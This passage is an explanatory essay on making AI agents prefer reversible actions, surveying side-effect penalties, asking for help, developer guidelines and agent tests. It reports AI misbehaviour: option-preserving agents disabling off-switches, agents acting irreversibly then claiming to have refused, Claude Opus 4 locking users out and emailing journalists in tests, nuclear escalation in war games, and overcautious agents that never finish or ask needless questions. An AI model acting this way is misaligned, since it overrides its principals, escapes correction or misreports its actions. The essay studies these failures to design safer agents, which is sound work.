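Missile warning has almost the reverse problem. Officers who dismiss an alarm find out within about half an hour whether they were right, but every alarm they have dismissed has been false, so there is no data for tuning the system's response to a real attack.

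## Building a preference for reversible steps into AI agents

A bank delays a suspicious payment because it has a rule for that situation. An AI agent, which chooses its own actions to complete a task, will eventually meet a situation that no rule covers. Its designers can prepare it by building a penalty for irreversible steps into its goal, by having it ask a person when it is unsure, or by giving it written instructions to be careful. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of the first two, mostly in simplified environments, while today's language models depend mainly on written instructions.

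### Charging for lost options

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. If the designer forgets about the vase in the hallway, the agent has no reason to walk around it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for closing off possibilities:

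total reward = task reward − *β* × (average loss of reachability over all states)

A state is one way the world could be. Its loss of reachability is how much harder it is to reach now than if the agent had done nothing, or zero if it is easier to reach. The designer chooses *β*, the weight given to the penalty.

A toy payment system has three states: waiting, on hold and sent. The agent can reach all three from waiting or on hold, but it can't undo a sent payment. If the payment would otherwise have stayed waiting, sending it makes two of the three states unreachable, so the average loss is 2/3. Putting it on hold leaves all three reachable. If *β* is 30, the agent will send the payment only if doing so earns at least 20 points more than holding it.

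An agent's effects have to be compared with what would happen if it did nothing, because comparing them with the starting state makes the agent meddle. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Some agents took the dish off the belt because eating sushi is irreversible. Comparing with a world where the agent had never acted caused a different problem. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step avoided both mistakes.

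*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures side effects by the goals an agent can achieve instead of the states it can reach. Its method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The method works because damage such as breaking expensive equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

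Their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when the agent has an off-switch. An agent keeps more options open by staying on than by being turned off, and in both papers, some agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch. A preference for keeping options open can therefore make an agent harder to correct unless it protects people's options as well as the agent's own.

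All these experiments took place in tiny grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version of their measure is impractical for anything more complex because it has to compare every pair of states.

### Learning what cannot be undone

Outside a toy world, nobody can list which states lead back to which. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate this from experience. A neural network takes two moments from the same run, in random order, and predicts which came first. If it is always right, as it could be with a whole egg and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible.

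The estimate was used as either a penalty or a veto. The agent could accept the penalty if the reward was large enough. The veto rejected any action that looked too hard to reverse and made the agent choose again. In a pole-balancing game, a controller that moved at random but had the veto kept the pole up seemingly without limit, while the best of the trained agents in the comparison managed 2,801 steps.

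The veto also worked in a world where walking on grass spoils it. The agent learned to reach its goal without stepping on the grass once. But the network had already been trained on runs by a random agent, which had no reason to avoid the grass. An agent has to make irreversible mistakes, at least in a simulation, before the network can recognise them, which is acceptable for spoiled grass but not for nuclear launches.

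The veto also needs a threshold. If it is too lenient, the agent will take some irreversible actions, and if it is too strict, the agent may never learn its task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using one threshold for every situation. It also notes that the network compares only moments close together in time, so it can miss a long route back to an earlier state.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

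Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%. Then it picks the plan with the best result in the worst of those models. If a mentor might do much better than that, the agent lets the mentor choose.

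Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which an unusual action is harmless and 8% to one in which it is a disaster. At 95% pessimism, the agent considers both models, so it avoids the action or defers. At 85%, it considers only the first and may go ahead.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that, by making the agent pessimistic enough, designers can make the chance that it ever causes an unprecedented event as small as they like. The designers don't have to list the possible disasters, but the event has to belong to a broad class that they fix in advance.

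These results assume that the agent's set of models includes a correct model of the world, and that the mentor's behaviour is among the kinds the agent considers. No computer could run the agent in its general form. The protection also covers only unprecedented events, so it would no longer apply to any disaster that the mentor had already caused.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids the need for a complete set of world models. In its setting, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of those chances over its lifetime. This is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

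They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the next. An agent that asks only occasionally has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough run a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

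The positive result assumes that the mentor's decisions follow a rule from a family simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent mostly follows the best rule it has found, but asks for help when the situation is too unlike every case in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Over time, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's and its rate of asking for help fall to zero.

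The rate at which the agent asks questions can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants, the guarantee allows about 100,000 questions in a million decisions when one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 when ten numbers do. These are upper limits. An agent might need far fewer questions, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to worlds where an action can permanently change what happens next. The agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking for help still fall towards zero.

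Three assumptions in the 2024 paper are hard to meet in missile warning:

- The mentor answers before anything else happens, so asking never makes a response too late.
- The mentor is almost always safe. No officer has a record of judging real nuclear attacks.
- Advice for one situation is nearly right for similar ones. In November 1979, the test data on NORAD's screens looked like a real attack but called for the opposite response.

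The third problem has a partial solution. If the agent also receives the direct sensor data, the two situations no longer look alike.

### What developers tell their models

In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to be careful that waste less time, such as making choices that are easy to reverse and getting on with other work in the meantime. It also says that a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, tells models to prefer approaches with few unexpected side effects, especially costly or irreversible ones, and to warn the user about them.

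Both companies also limit what a model may do about wrongdoing it discovers. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to more or less rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't trust Claude's judgement enough and a mistake could do serious harm. OpenAI tells its models not to contact the authorities or otherwise intervene outside the conversation on their own initiative.

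These instructions are a good start, but they give no base rates or time limits, so the model has to judge when a pause is worth the delay. Tests from 2026 suggest that models often judge this badly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests 17 models on pairs of tasks. In one example, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check that the seat is available before cancelling. Some agents instead took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

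*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports something similar. In one set of tests, the user asked for a cancellation and a second record also matched the request. When the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with the cancellation, it mentioned the second match 63% of the time, but only afterwards. Someone who read only its final message might think it had been careful.

A false accusation is a kind of false alarm, and *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when somebody wrongly says their finished work is broken. Many agents damaged correct work by trying to repair it. One remedy was a gate in the surrounding software that blocked destructive steps until the agent cited checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The gate cut this damage by about 72% across two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3.

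A written rule that demanded the same kind of evidence cut the damage by about 69%, so instructions can work well if they name a specific check. The rule was also better than the gate at stopping agents from accepting the accusation, but the gate can still block the action after an agent has been fooled.

### Reporting a crime that may not exist

In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on the testing of Claude Opus 4, called a system card. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", it often took drastic action. It sometimes locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. In one test, it worked for an invented drug company, found signs of faked trial data and emailed regulators.

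The scenarios were artificial and the instructions encouraged boldness, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the model did skip the middle option of keeping a copy of the evidence and raising the matter with someone at the company. Unlike locking an account, which an administrator can reverse, sending an accusation to a journalist can't be undone.

The alarm can also be completely false. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its stock had arrived, failed to refill the machine and decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the usual $2 daily fee kept appearing, the model took it for a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. The fee was in its original instructions, so rereading them would have shown that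 the charge was expected.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025), a more systematic study, suggests that the options available to a model affect what it does. Telling models to act morally made them report apparent misconduct to outsiders more often, while giving them more tools and a detailed workflow made them do so less often. This is encouraging for anyone designing a hold, though a model focused on its workflow might also miss real misconduct.

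### War games

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models play eight invented countries for 14 turns. The available actions ranged from waiting to a full nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Newer models have produced similar results.

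In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 crisis games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
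|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Each model appeared only about 14 times, and the percentages are shares of those appearances. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. Both of its cases happened because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, so the rival had to respond to a real strike without knowing it was unintended.

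No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The mildest step any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. A hold also has a deadline, so a model that waits at first may act drastically as time runs out. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and a player who was losing on the last turn could gain nothing by waiting.

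Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose a response in 76 escalation scenarios, varying the countries and wording. They asked each model every question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and chose either to use them or to threaten to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked such a model the same question twice could get very different advice.

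None of these games tests whether a model prefers to delay when an alarm is doubtful. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models could not ask for more information. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models made a single decision in the last round of a game, where a nuclear launch won outright and the other side couldn't retaliate, so waiting had no value. The experiment modelled on Petrov's position included a misleading warning, but offered only the choice to launch or not. Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a language model a possibly false attack warning and lets it delay.

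### When doing nothing does the damage

A preference for reversible steps can favour inaction even when inaction makes the harm permanent. In the earlier toy payment system, for example, payments might instead go out automatically unless somebody stops them. Doing nothing then leads to "sent", so sending the payment removes no option that inaction would have kept. The penalty is zero for both sending and holding, so the agent no longer prefers to hold the payment, even though the customer now needs it to.

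Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so an agent judged against doing nothing gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest comparing with a safer default, such as following the road, but admit that such a default is hard to define for every task.

Anthropic's constitution is similar in that Claude can always obey its absolute prohibitions by refusing to act, although the document warns that refusing isn't automatically safe in other ways. The best answer to this objection is probably to directly count the harm from waiting, as the three-choice rule does with *d*. An agent that knows a payment will go out in ten seconds can then treat the hold as urgent.

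### An agent that never acts

Turner and colleagues' experiments show how too much caution makes an agent useless. Finishing the task ended the game, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any of its extra goals. When the penalty for losing that ability had a weight above 1, it outweighed the reward for finishing, so the agent never finished. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

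Language models can also be too hesitant. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found that some agents asked for clarification when nothing was unclear. Unnecessary questions waste a little time and, worse, add to the alarm fatigue of the person answering them.

This objection is a reason for an agent to ask less often, not to stop asking. The agent can work freely on anything it can undo and ask only before a step it can't. It can also prepare that step in advance, so the person has one clear decision to make.

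### A drastic step called temporary

If an agent knows that its designers favour temporary steps, it may describe whatever it wants to do as temporary, without necessarily lying. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and called it "controlled" and "strictly limited". Those words describe what the model intended, and are weak evidence of whether anyone could reverse the strikes or stop the other side from responding.

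The label should therefore come from what the action does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own memory, which software can always roll back, from the agent's effects on the outside world. It classifies each action by whether another action would restore the world to its previous state. Designers can classify each tool's actions this way before the agent starts work.

*POLAR* (2026) goes further by working out the steps that would undo an action and showing them to a person before they approve it. A reviewer can challenge a list of steps more easily than the word "temporary". But the list may still be misleading. For a frozen bank account, it would contain one easy step, lifting the freeze, which doesn't repair the damage from missed payments. A useful list would also include the deadline for undoing the action and the harm that would remain afterwards.

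### A test of the preference

A good test would give an agent an alarm and let it act on the alarm, dismiss it or hold. While holding, the agent could use tools to look for more evidence. The tester would vary the base rate, the harm from delay and the reversibility of the response, and use the three-choice rule to work out the best answer.

Suppose the alarm is 100 times as likely when the event is real as when it is not. With base rates of about one in 200,000, one in 1,900 and one in 68, the chance that the event is real is 0.05%, 5% or 60%. Acting on a false alarm and missing a real event each lose 1,000 points, and a hold loses 20. A hold always shows whether the event is real, but the response may then come too late. In the last column, the response is easy to undo, so acting on a false alarm loses only 10 points.

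| Chance the event is real | Irreversible response, 10% chance that a hold makes it too late | Irreversible response, 90% chance that a hold makes it too late | Response that is easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 5% | Hold | Dismiss | Act |
| 60% | Hold | Act | Act |

An agent that always held would be right in only two of the nine cases, so it couldn't score well just by seeming cautious. One that always dismissed the alarm would be right in four, and one that always acted would be right in three.

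These cases test whether the agent can weigh the losses. To measure a preference, the tester needs cases where two options are equally good. With a 5% chance of a real event and a 10% chance that the hold makes the response too late, holding and dismissing are equally good when the hold itself causes a loss of 45. If the agent keeps choosing the hold until that loss reaches 90, it accepts an extra expected loss of 45 to keep its options open. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the designers trust the stated probabilities.

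Several practices from existing tests would make the results more reliable. Testers should score agents on their actions, because agents sometimes claim to have refused after acting. They should also repeat each case and shuffle the options, as Jensen and colleagues did. Some cases should describe an irreversible step as temporary, and others should give a reversible step an alarming name, to test whether the agent checks the effects or trusts the label.

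The test should also continue after the hold begins. An agent might hold but gather no evidence, or learn that the alarm was false and leave the hold in place, much as the US bomber crews stayed on alert in June 1980. The tester should record how long the agent takes to lift a hold once the evidence is clear, and what it does if time runs out while the evidence is still mixed.
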